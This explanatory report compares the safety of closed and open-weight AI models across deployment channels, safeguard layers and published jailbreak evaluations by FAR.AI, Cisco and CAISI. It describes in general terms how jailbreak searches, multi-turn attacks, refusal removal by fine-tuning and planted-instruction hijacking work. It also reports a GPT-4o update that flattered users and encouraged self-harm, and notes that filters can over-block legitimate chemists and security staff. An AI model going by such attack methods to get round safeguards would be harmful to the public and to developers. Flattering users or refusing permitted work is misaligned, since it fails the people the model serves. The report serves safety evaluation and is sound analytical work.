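# Comparing the safety of frontier and open-weight AI models: safeguards, deployment channels and developer responses

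## Models, safeguards and ways of access

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer. People can misuse some of these abilities to cause serious harm, so developers build protections into their models and around them. Independent testers, including government institutes and research organisations, try to get past these protections and publish how often they succeed. Readers use the results to rank developers, or to argue over whether models that anyone can download are more dangerous than models that stay on a company's servers.

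Whether a test result supports a conclusion about a model's safety depends on what was tested. Two tests of "the same model" may examine quite different systems, such as the model's weights running without safeguards on a rented machine and a commercial service with several filters and human reviewers.

### Weights, openness and the frontier

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and users can access the model only through services that the developer controls or licenses.

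Calling a model "open-weight" claims less than calling it "open source", although the press often uses the terms interchangeably. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Next come models available through an app, then through an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends requests), then through an API that also permits fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data). All of these count as closed. Models count as open once their weights can be downloaded, and at the far end the developer publishes weights, data and code without restricting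 their use.

A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) defines the term more exactly in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), where a model is on the frontier if its estimated capability exceeds that of every earlier model from developers in the same country. This definition applies whether or not the weights can be downloaded, so a model can be both frontier and open-weight. Many closed models are far below the frontier. The same company can release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI keeps the weights of its flagship models private, but in August 2025 it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

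Open-weight models also vary widely. Among the ten open-weight text models with the most downloads in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some were about 400 times as large as others. Size is only a rough proxy for capability, but a finding about one of these models need not hold for the rest.

### One harmful request, with and without a host

AI models can have two kinds of safeguards. The developer trains model-level safeguards into the weights, and the main one is a tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards run outside the model, and whoever hosts the model operates them.

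Suppose someone asks a hosted closed model to write a program that steals passwords from a company's network. The request's route through the safeguards, as described here, is a composite, because developers differ widely in the safeguards they apply. On a real service, several of the checks may run at the same time.

The first safeguard applies to the account. A developer that runs its own service can ask customers who they are and treat some of them differently, so the same prompt can get different answers depending on who sends it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two such measures for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The company sets a stricter boundary for accounts that it considers higher-risk, and it at first limits the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

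An input classifier then scores the text of the request and can block it before the model produces anything. Harmful requests can be hard to detect because people can encode them, place them inside images or spread them over several harmless-looking messages. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends filters that handle encoded and extracted text and consider the earlier conversation.

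If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They do this by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations and human ratings. They also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. This method needs specific examples of failure, so developers have to keep patching the model as attackers look for new weaknesses.

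Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning monitor checks those steps and can detect that the model is preparing a harmful answer, even when the final text is in code or another language. A related type of monitor checks the model's internal signals instead of its written reasoning. OpenAI added classifiers of this type against cyber abuse with GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor. The monitor that OpenAI describes for Astra's reasoning and actions looks for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself, which can occur without a malicious user.

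An output classifier checks the answer on its way to the user. The developer can also search past conversations for signs of abuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations, trained staff who then assess them in context, and loss of access for users who plan violence with its tools. Our password thief might get one useful answer but lose access before getting another.

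Engineers call this defence in depth. It uses several independent layers so that one failure does not decide the outcome. Adding safeguards also has drawbacks. Filters need extra computing power, and OpenAI expects Astra's checks to slow, pause or stop some legitimate work, including that of network defenders.

If the same person downloads an open-weight model of similar ability and sends it the request on their own server, the model's trained refusal is the only safeguard left, unless the user adds others. There is no account to check, no classifier screens the request or the answer, no monitor follows the model's reasoning, and no reviewer sees the conversation.

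Some users have reason to add safeguards themselves. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that a company running a model in-house takes over the access controls, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement. In return, it keeps sensitive data off other people's servers. Developers can also publish filters with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The password thief is unlikely to install them at all. The thief also controls the software that runs the model, which allows forms of manipulation that a hosted service can rule out. Another option is weight modification, which means changing the model's parameters, by fine-tuning or otherwise, until it no longer refuses.

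A developer that hosts its model can also reverse an update after release. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not recall. A platform such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can take a file down, which hinders casual users, but determined users will look for another copy.

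The loss of central control also produces much of the benefit of open weights. Outsiders can study an open-weight model closely. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

### Four deployment channels

A deployment channel is the route by which a person or company uses a model. Four of them matter for comparisons of safety.

| Deployment channel | Who runs the model | Who controls the safeguards |
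|---|---|---|
| The developer's app | The developer | The developer, at every layer |
| The developer's API | The developer | The developer; the customer can add filters of its own |
| Another company's hosting | The hosting company | For open weights, the host chooses the system-level safeguards; for closed weights, control depends on the terms between developer and host |
| Self-hosted weights | The user | The user, who can also alter or remove the trained refusal |

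An open-weight model may be available through all four channels at once, including as a download. Its developer can use classifiers and reviewers in its own app, but the download does not include them. A closed model is available through at most the other three channels.

The developer's own two channels, the app and the API, also differ. An app serves its user directly. An API often serves another company's product, and the developer may know that company but not the people who use the product. Safeguards can also behave differently in the two channels. If the misalignment monitor pauses one of Astra's tasks in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action before the model continues, whereas over the API the task stops.

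Hosting by another company is the least transparent of the four channels. Users cannot tell from the model's name on the host's website which filters run around it, and two hosts of the same open-weight model may well use different ones. A tester therefore has to state the channel along with the model's name. CAISI warns that its own results might have differed through a developer's or a third party's API.

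The configuration under test is the exact model version, channel, safeguards and settings that a report examined. If a developer treats flagged users more strictly, the configuration should arguably also include whether the tester's account was flagged.

### Jailbreaks, hijacking and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a homework tutor might be designed to explain exercises but never give finished solutions. A pupil could jailbreak it by claiming to be the teacher and asking for an answer key. A universal jailbreak can be reused across most of a domain, as hers could if it worked on most exercises in the book. Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical threats or cyberattacks.

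Agent hijacking, often called indirect prompt injection, is an attack through instructions planted in data that an agent reads. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by reading mail or editing files. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's email, and one message tells any AI assistant to put "pancake breakfast" in the calendar for Friday. If the agent adds the entry, it has been hijacked. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. CAISI tests for hijacking with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. A model that refuses harmful requests well may not resist planted instructions as well, so the two abilities need to be measured separately.

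Testers express both as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or test scenarios that a grader counts as successful. The pupil tries five phrasings on each of eight exercises, 40 attempts in all, and gets ten solutions:

ASR = successful attempts / all attempts = 10 / 40 = 25%

If those ten successes fall on six different exercises, the success rate by exercise is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Both figures are correct descriptions of the same results. They also depend on whether the grader counts half a solution as a success.

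Static attacks are fixed in advance, while adaptive attacks change in response to what the target does. Adaptive attacks are usually stronger but take more resources. Testers who find a weakness may tell the developer before they publish, so that the developer can fix it or the testers can correct their report. Because of this practice, called coordinated disclosure, a service may have changed since the testing described in a published report.

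### Three questions in one

Reports on the safety of models tend to merge three questions that need separate tests.

To assess how safe a developer's service is, a tester uses the developer's app or API with all the usual safeguards on. The results are useful to schools or businesses that want to buy access, and to anyone judging how carefully the developer runs its product. They apply only to that service on the days of the test.

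Testing how safe a model is as downloaded requires running the original weights on the tester's own machine without added filters, so that the model's trained refusals are the only safeguard. An organisation that plans to host a model itself needs this result, which also indicates what people will encounter if they download the model and use it unmodified.

Refusal rates are of little use for judging how dangerous a model is once someone has modified it to remove the refusals. The danger depends on how much the modified model can do, how much effort the change took, and whether the same person could have got equal help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "marginal risk" for this last consideration, meaning the additional risk from a release beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The increase from each release can look acceptable on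 its own, but the increases can still add up over a series of releases.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, compares models that were accessed in different ways. In its safeguard tests, CAISI used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs, with system-level safeguards on. It downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own cloud servers without additional safeguards. The resulting charts therefore compare the American models as services with the Chinese models as downloads. CAISI states that it did not test any version whose trained safeguards had been removed.

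Users cannot download a closed model's weights, but the model can still be modified in two ways. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and Casper and colleagues cite several papers that demonstrated tampering by this route. Thieves could also steal the weights, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

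## How attack effort and scoring rules set the result

The pupil who tricked the homework tutor into giving ten solutions had a success rate of 25% if one counts attempts, or 75% if one counts exercises. Testers of real models must also decide how many attacks to try, how much skill to put into them, which requests to use, how complete an answer must be to count, and how reliably an attack must work to be included in the total. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is a useful example because Timm and colleagues published most of these choices along with the results.

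The leaderboard covers four closed models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. Its main measure is how many universal jailbreaks a fixed-size search finds in each model, and its best-known figure is the cost of finding one.

### The attacks and the requests

The testers assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They rewrote the originals because developers tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. Twenty-three of the blocks carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or a half-finished document. The other 44 are additions. Some supply context, such as a claim of authority, some change the form of the text, and six are fixed follow-up messages. Each attack combines one of the 23 carriers with a selection of additions, at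 most one of which changes the text's form. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so the testers tried only a sample.

A program picked the first sample of 1,000 attacks at random, spread evenly over the 23 carriers. One experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) then composed another 500 from the same blocks. The red-teamer also had to use all the carriers equally, but could keep the additions that usually work and leave out those that usually fail. Comparing the two samples gives an idea of what one person's experience adds. All 1,500 attacks are static.

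The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests in each domain are technical questions whose content is dangerous whatever the asker's motive. The other half are less technical but openly state a harmful purpose. A model may detect a stated harmful purpose but miss a dangerous technical detail, so using both kinds of request makes it harder for an attack to pass the test by luck.

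Two outside experts reviewed each technical request. In chemistry and explosives, they sometimes disagreed about whether a request was clearly harmful, because the same procedures can have industrial or educational uses. Timm and colleagues reply that the models classified the requests as harmful. When the testers asked for a simple label, three of the four models either labelled the request harmful or blocked it in all 360 cases, and Grok 4.5 did so in all but one.

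### Three stages and three graders

Running every attack on every request against four models would take more than two million prompts. To save money, the testers applied a three-stage filter separately in each domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share that must succeed | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% | 54 |

The filter rejects few attacks that would have counted. An attack that works on exactly three quarters of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage. One that works on only a quarter has an 11% chance and, if it passes, less than a 1% chance of passing the second stage.

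An attack counts as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeds at least 54 times in at least one domain. An attack that succeeds on 53 of the 72 requests adds nothing to the total, just like one that always fails, so two models with no universal jailbreaks may still differ in how often they give harmful answers.

Three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4-mini, judge each answer. One scores how fully the answer complies with the request, another scores whether it addresses what the attacker wanted, and the third checks it against a list of harmful details. One grader is not enough, as the homework tutor example shows. The tutor could comply with a full solution to a different exercise, which would be irrelevant, or give the pupil relevant advice to set up an equation and solve it, which contains little of the solution.

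Each grader gives a score between 0 and 1. To pass, an answer needs at least 0.75 for compliance, 0.75 for relevance and 0.5 on the list of details. The last threshold is lower because the lists are long and an answer can be dangerous without covering every detail. The testers compiled the lists from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model.

### How grader error moves the count

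To check the graders, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders' results matched the human labels for 89.0% of them. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

These figures include a correction to the first comparison, which gave a false-positive rate of 2.9% and a false-negative rate of 28.5%. Reviewers relabelled the 84 disputed answers without seeing the earlier verdicts, and agreed with the graders on 18. They did not recheck the 516 answers on which graders and people had agreed, so the correction could only raise the agreement.

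The graders missed almost a quarter of successful jailbreaks on average. At that rate, an attack that worked on all 72 requests in a domain would be credited with about 55 successes, only one more than the 54 it needs to meet the 75% threshold. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, the same attack would be credited with about 48 and fail.

This calculation is probably too harsh, because a strong attack should produce more long, detailed answers, which graders are less likely to miss. Ten expert-guided attacks did meet the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four leaderboard models, but API filters are a simpler explanation for most of that result. When the testers sent the biology requests with no attack, the filters blocked most of them before the model answered, including at least 97% for Gemini 3.1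 Pro and over 80% for Grok 4.5. Still, Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the counts are low estimates.

They argue that the errors don't affect the comparison between models, since the graders missed similar shares of real jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The red team also labelled 200 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after the review none was a real jailbreak, so no such rate can be calculated for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The sample suggests that these models rarely complied, although both are older than the versions on the leaderboard.

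### Finds and their cost

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost per find by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert-guided sample was half the size of the random one, so the rates differ by more than the counts. The share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% under random search to 77% under expert guidance for Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One person's choice of ingredients changed each model's result far more than switching between the models did. It also reduced the relative gap between them, from 3.5 times as high a rate for Grok as for Gemini to 1.7 times. A report that gave only one of the searches could fairly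 describe the two models as quite different or as similar, depending on which search it gave.

The expertise mostly made attacks stronger where the models were already weak. The ten combinations of these two models with the five domains ranked in nearly the same order by average success rate in both samples (rank correlation 0.93). For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert found no more universal jailbreaks than were found by chance.

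FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), combines the two samples and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Many of these attacks share the same building blocks, so "distinct" overstates how different they are. An attacker needs only one weakness, and the totals indicate how easily a search succeeds, but they do not show how many separate weaknesses a developer has to fix.

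The cost per find is an average, the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying back gives the approximate spending on each random search:

Grok 4.5: 63 finds × $58 = about $3,650, or $3.65 per attack

Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 finds × $278 = about $5,000, or $5.00 per attack

Grok yields 63 finds per 1,000 attacks, so an attacker needs about 16 attacks for each find. At $3.65 per attack, that costs $58. A find on Gemini takes about 56 attacks at $5.00 each, or about $280, which is 4.8 times as much. This is because a find on Gemini takes 3.5 times as many attacks and each attack costs 1.4 times as much. The cost per attack depends on token prices, the length of the answers and how many attacks reach the later stages. If Google halved its prices, Gemini would look easier to break on this measure even though its safeguards were the same.

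Appendix B of the paper estimates the cost in another way. It imagines an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak, tests each candidate on eight requests, and confirms the survivors on many more:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried per find × correction for near-duplicates

With the 103 requests used for confirmation, an attack whose true success rate is 75% has a 5% chance of passing the statistical test, while one with a true rate of 85% has an 80% chance. The correction for near-duplicates raises the estimated effort when most of the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because an attacker who has not yet thought of that idea must search longer.

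By this formula, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. Cyber is the most expensive domain for both. Yet FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at a simple average of $24 per find. The two measures may disagree because successful cyber attacks closely resemble each other, but whatever the reason, the order of the domains depends on how cost is defined.

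### What zero finds can show

The average spending per universal jailbreak is undefined for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the searches found none. They can only set an upper limit on how common universal jailbreaks are. If a fraction *p* of all possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing every one in 1,000 random tries would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.30%, or three in 1,000, a result known as the rule of three.

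The paper's chart of finds uses a slightly different method, the Wilson interval, whose upper limit for zero finds in *n* tries is:

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84) = 3.84 / 1,003.84 = about 0.38%

Either way, the result is compatible with there being no universal jailbreaks or a few in every 1,000 attacks. The testers' building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean the testers missed over 100,000 working attacks. The limit applies only to attacks built from these blocks.

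Appendix B converts the limit into a dollar amount by substituting three finds for zero, which gives $14,200. The paper describes this as the least an attacker would probably have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. The figure is the same for every model and domain without a find, including Grok and Gemini in biology, so it cannot be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol or to show that either is better protected in biology than Grok.

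FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking a model varies "over a hundredfold" is based on comparing this limit of $14,200 with Grok's $58, a ratio of about 245. But the $58 is a simple average, while the limit comes from the formula in Appendix B. If the formula is used for both, Grok's median over the five domains is $164 and the ratio falls to about 87. If the attacker also skips the quick test on eight requests and goes straight to the full confirmation, Grok's median rises to $925 while the limit stays the same, so the ratio is about 15. Counting only finds, Grok had 63 per 1,000 and the two stronger models had at most about three, a ratio of at least about 21.

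All of these ratios are minimums, and the models rank in the same order under each. Timm and colleagues also varied the size of the first test, the 75% threshold and several other settings, and Grok always took the least effort to break, followed by Gemini. The data support dividing the models into two stronger and two weaker ones much better than they support any particular ratio.

The press release goes further, claiming that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". This is true of universal jailbreaks, but GPT-5.6 Sol did fail in a separate check, in which the testers sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no attack. It gave a harmful answer to one cyber request. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for one explosives request, Grok 4.5 for 15 requests and Claude Fable 5 for none.

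### What the leaderboard leaves out

The test's largest omission is adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues agree that these can succeed where static ones stop working, but consider them too expensive to run for so many combinations of attacks and requests. They leave them for a later version and present the current test as a minimum that any frontier model should meet. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI head Adam Gleave likewise describes the test as deliberately easier than it could be.

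OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 shows how much this may matter. FAR.AI put it through the same two searches and found no universal jailbreak. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found one before the model's release, with six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and AISI could not properly test the final version, so the two results may have involved different safeguards. Even if the safeguards were identical, the results would be compatible, because people who learn from each refusal can find attacks that are not in a fixed sample.

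AISI measures the strength of a model's safeguards by the hours of expert work needed to break them, which avoids the problem of token prices. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies reports that every system eventually broke, in times ranging from ten minutes to seven hours. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that later public tests by the company Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

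The leaderboard tests plain chat through the API. Each attack is one message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up, and the models have no tools and carry out no tasks. The authors respond that they want to know whether safeguards stop a model from complying, and that they tested all four models the same way. This is reasonable for a written recipe but less informative about cyberattacks, where an attacker might prefer an agent that does the work itself. The cost estimates also include only the price of using the API and leave out the effort of replacing a banned account, so the dollar figure doesn't reflect how quickly a developer bans attackers.

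Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. To be labelled a success, an answer needed enough detail for an expert to assess it, but the human labellers were not experts in the five domains, and a detailed recipe that would fail in practice still counts. Earlier research had found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, and add that the difference in finds is too large for the tax to change the ranking. That is persuasive for the ranking, but the number of finds is still a poor measure of how much help an attacker would get.

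The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a scale that puts this question first. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scale for cyberattacks rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many types of attack it serves, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. FAR.AI's cost per find corresponds to the last point. A jailbreak that costs $58 to find could still get zero for added ability if the same help is available elsewhere. The Forum advises against relying on the scale until it finishes the draft.

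The testers used somewhat different settings for each model, although the press release refers to "identical conditions". They allowed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) per response, Grok 4.5 up to 30,000 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 8,192. They also ran the first stage with medium reasoning effort for Claude and GPT and high effort for the other two. Timm and colleagues reply that the smallest token limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses, and that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. If so, neither difference can explain why Grok and Gemini did worse, because the higher reasoning effort favoured them and any harmful text lost to the token limit would have reduced Gemini's count.

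A model could also reach the top of the leaderboard by refusing too much. In the check without attacks, the API blocked all 360 harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model could answer. Blocking them was correct, but the test included no harmless questions on the same subjects, so it cannot show whether the API also blocks such questions from chemists and security staff. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its over 1,010 expert-written harmful prompts with a harmless counterpart and reports a score for unnecessary refusals alongside its risk score.

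F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, reached a similar order with a different scoring method. Claude Fable 5 entered its security index in first place and Grok 4.5 in last in August 2026, according to *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026). This agreement makes it less likely that the extremes are a product of FAR.AI's rules. It may not last, since a later edition of the index, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has a newer model, Grok 4.7, in third place. FAR.AI's July results cover only the four models named above, and all four developers have since released newer ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon.

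All four models on the leaderboard are closed, and FAR.AI tested each through its developer's API, so the whole spread, from 63 finds in 1,000 to none, is among closed models. Keeping the weights private lets a developer build strong safeguards around a model, but two of the four developers had safeguards that failed against a cheap and largely public set of attacks. The leaderboard offers no evidence on whether open-weight models would do better or worse.

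### One prompt or a whole conversation

Two studies by the technology company Cisco cover both frontier and open-weight models and show that the form of an attack can strongly change how models rank. Each compares single-turn attacks, which use one prompt, with multi-turn attacks, which continue over a conversation. Cisco's multi-turn attacks are adaptive, so the attacker can rephrase a refused request, adopt a role or move gradually from harmless questions to harmful ones. Some of FAR.AI's attacks are also multi-turn, but they are static because their follow-ups are fixed.

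In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also had another AI model hold conversations with it. A language model judged the results.

| Open-weight model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
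| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Every model did worse in conversation than on single prompts, and the average attack success rate rose from 13% to 64%. The models' ranking also changed. Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tied on single prompts, but attacks in conversation succeeded considerably more often against Phi-4. Google's Gemma was in the weaker half on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversation.

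Chang and colleagues suggest that the developers' priorities explain much of this. They infer from the developers' own documents that Google puts more weight on safety and Meta leaves more of it to the companies that deploy Llama. The models also differ greatly in size. Gemma-3-1B, with about one billion parameters, is by far the smallest and may be too weak to follow some of the longer attacks or to produce the harmful content requested. The study cannot separate this explanation from better safety training.

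The second study, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, covers 15 closed models, with 2,006 single prompts for each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. These are some of the results:

| Closed model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
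| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Grok 4.1 Fast and Nova 2 Lite looked equally weak against single-turn attacks, which succeeded about 34% of the time against each. Under multi-turn attacks, Grok had the highest attack success rate of the 15 models and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 18% to 73%, while the rates for all three of Amazon's Nova models fell. With over 2,000 prompts and roughly 470 multi-turn attacks per model, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not changes this large.

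It is harder to tell how much of the change comes from having a conversation. The two parts of the study use attacks with different content categories and techniques. The single prompts that succeeded most often included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, whereas the conversations had categories such as murder and deforestation. A model that improves in the multi-turn test may be better at handling long conversations, or it may have been weak against single-prompt tricks that the multi-turn test does not contain. Conley and Chang say their comparison shows where failures concentrate rather than what causes them.

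The success rate also depends on whether a study counts attacks or conversations. Conley and Chang count attacks, and a conversation contains 4.8 of them on average. If one of five attacks in a conversation succeeds, the success rate is 20% by attack and 100% by conversation. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer would care more about the rate by conversation, which the headline results do not include.

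Neither study reports a grader check like the one FAR.AI published. Chang and colleagues warn that their automated judge may have produced false positives and false negatives. Conley and Chang reused the success labels in Cisco's data without regrading the answers, and they tell readers not to treat an attack success rate as a true rate of harm. A 50-point gap would remain even with considerable grader error, but the small differences among the Claude models, whose rates range from 11% to 16% in conversation, might not.

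These rates also measure something different from FAR.AI's counts. Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in later Claude models. The same model could produce both results, because a few scattered successes raise the attack success rate but fall far short of the 75% success in one domain that FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak.

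### Setting Cisco's two studies side by side

The average multi-turn ASR was 64% for the eight open-weight models and works out at about 28% for the 15 closed ones. Because one company produced both studies and used several of the same conversational strategies, the gap could be read as clear evidence that open-weight models are easier to jailbreak.

The single-turn results show the opposite pattern. The open-weight models averaged 13%, while the closed models averaged at least 15%, even if every model missing from the table above did as well as the best of the 15. This does not show that closed models have weaker safeguards against single prompts. Their average is high mainly because the three Nova models did so badly, and the newer study used a different and larger set of prompts, which Cisco chose partly because they were known to succeed often.

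The multi-turn averages have the same weaknesses, even though their direction may seem more plausible. The studies were six months apart, and each average depends heavily on which models were chosen. Most of the open-weight models were small or old when Cisco tested them, while the closed group included several developers' latest flagships and five versions of Claude. A closed group with fewer Claude models and more from xAI would have a much higher average. To compare the classes properly, Cisco would have to choose models of similar ability and run the same attacks on both classes at the same time, with the same judge.

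Taken separately, the studies support a narrower finding. Attacks succeeded more often in multi-turn conversations than with single prompts against all eight open-weight models and at least ten of the 15 closed ones. A low single-turn attack success rate is therefore poor evidence that a model, open or closed, will withstand a persistent attacker.

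## Hosted services and downloaded weights

Cisco's two studies do not establish whether open-weight models are easier to jailbreak than closed ones, partly because the studies used different attacks at different times. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, avoids this problem by sending US and Chinese models the same requests within one evaluation. The comparison is still unfair if the models run behind different safeguards. Most of the US models in CAISI's evaluations are closed and the Chinese ones are open-weight, so the developer's country, the openness of the weights and the deployment channel nearly always vary together.

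### DeepSeek: 94% against 8%

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best-known result comes from a test that combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

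Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives slightly different figures for requests about phishing, malware and similar uses: 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. In both sets of figures, the gap is more than 80 percentage points.

CAISI's announcement names the models but does not state how the testers accessed each one. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the weights locally and did not use the developers' APIs. This is plausible for the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, which anyone can download, but very unlikely for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep those weights private. CAISI almost certainly used these three through a service that the developers control or license. Neither source states which system-level safeguards were on, so the 8% could reflect the models' training, the filters around them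 or both.

The presence of gpt-oss among the US models helps somewhat, because it is open-weight too. If CAISI ran it in the same way as R1-0528, the difference between these two models would come from the weights alone. The announcement gives only one figure for all the US reference models, but that figure still sets a limit. Suppose the 8% is a simple average over all four. Then their rates add up to 32%, and gpt-oss cannot have responded to more than 32% of the requests even if the other three refused everything:

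smallest possible gap between R1-0528 and gpt-oss = 94 − 32 = 62 percentage points

This estimate assumes that gpt-oss was part of the average and ran without added filters. If so, the gap between two downloaded models accounts for at least 62 of the 86 points, and system-level safeguards cannot explain that part. Cisco's multi-turn attacks also succeeded about twice as often against DeepSeek v3.1 as against the smaller gpt-oss model. DeepSeek's trained refusals were probably much weaker than OpenAI's in 2025, although the headline comparison is not good evidence of how much weaker.

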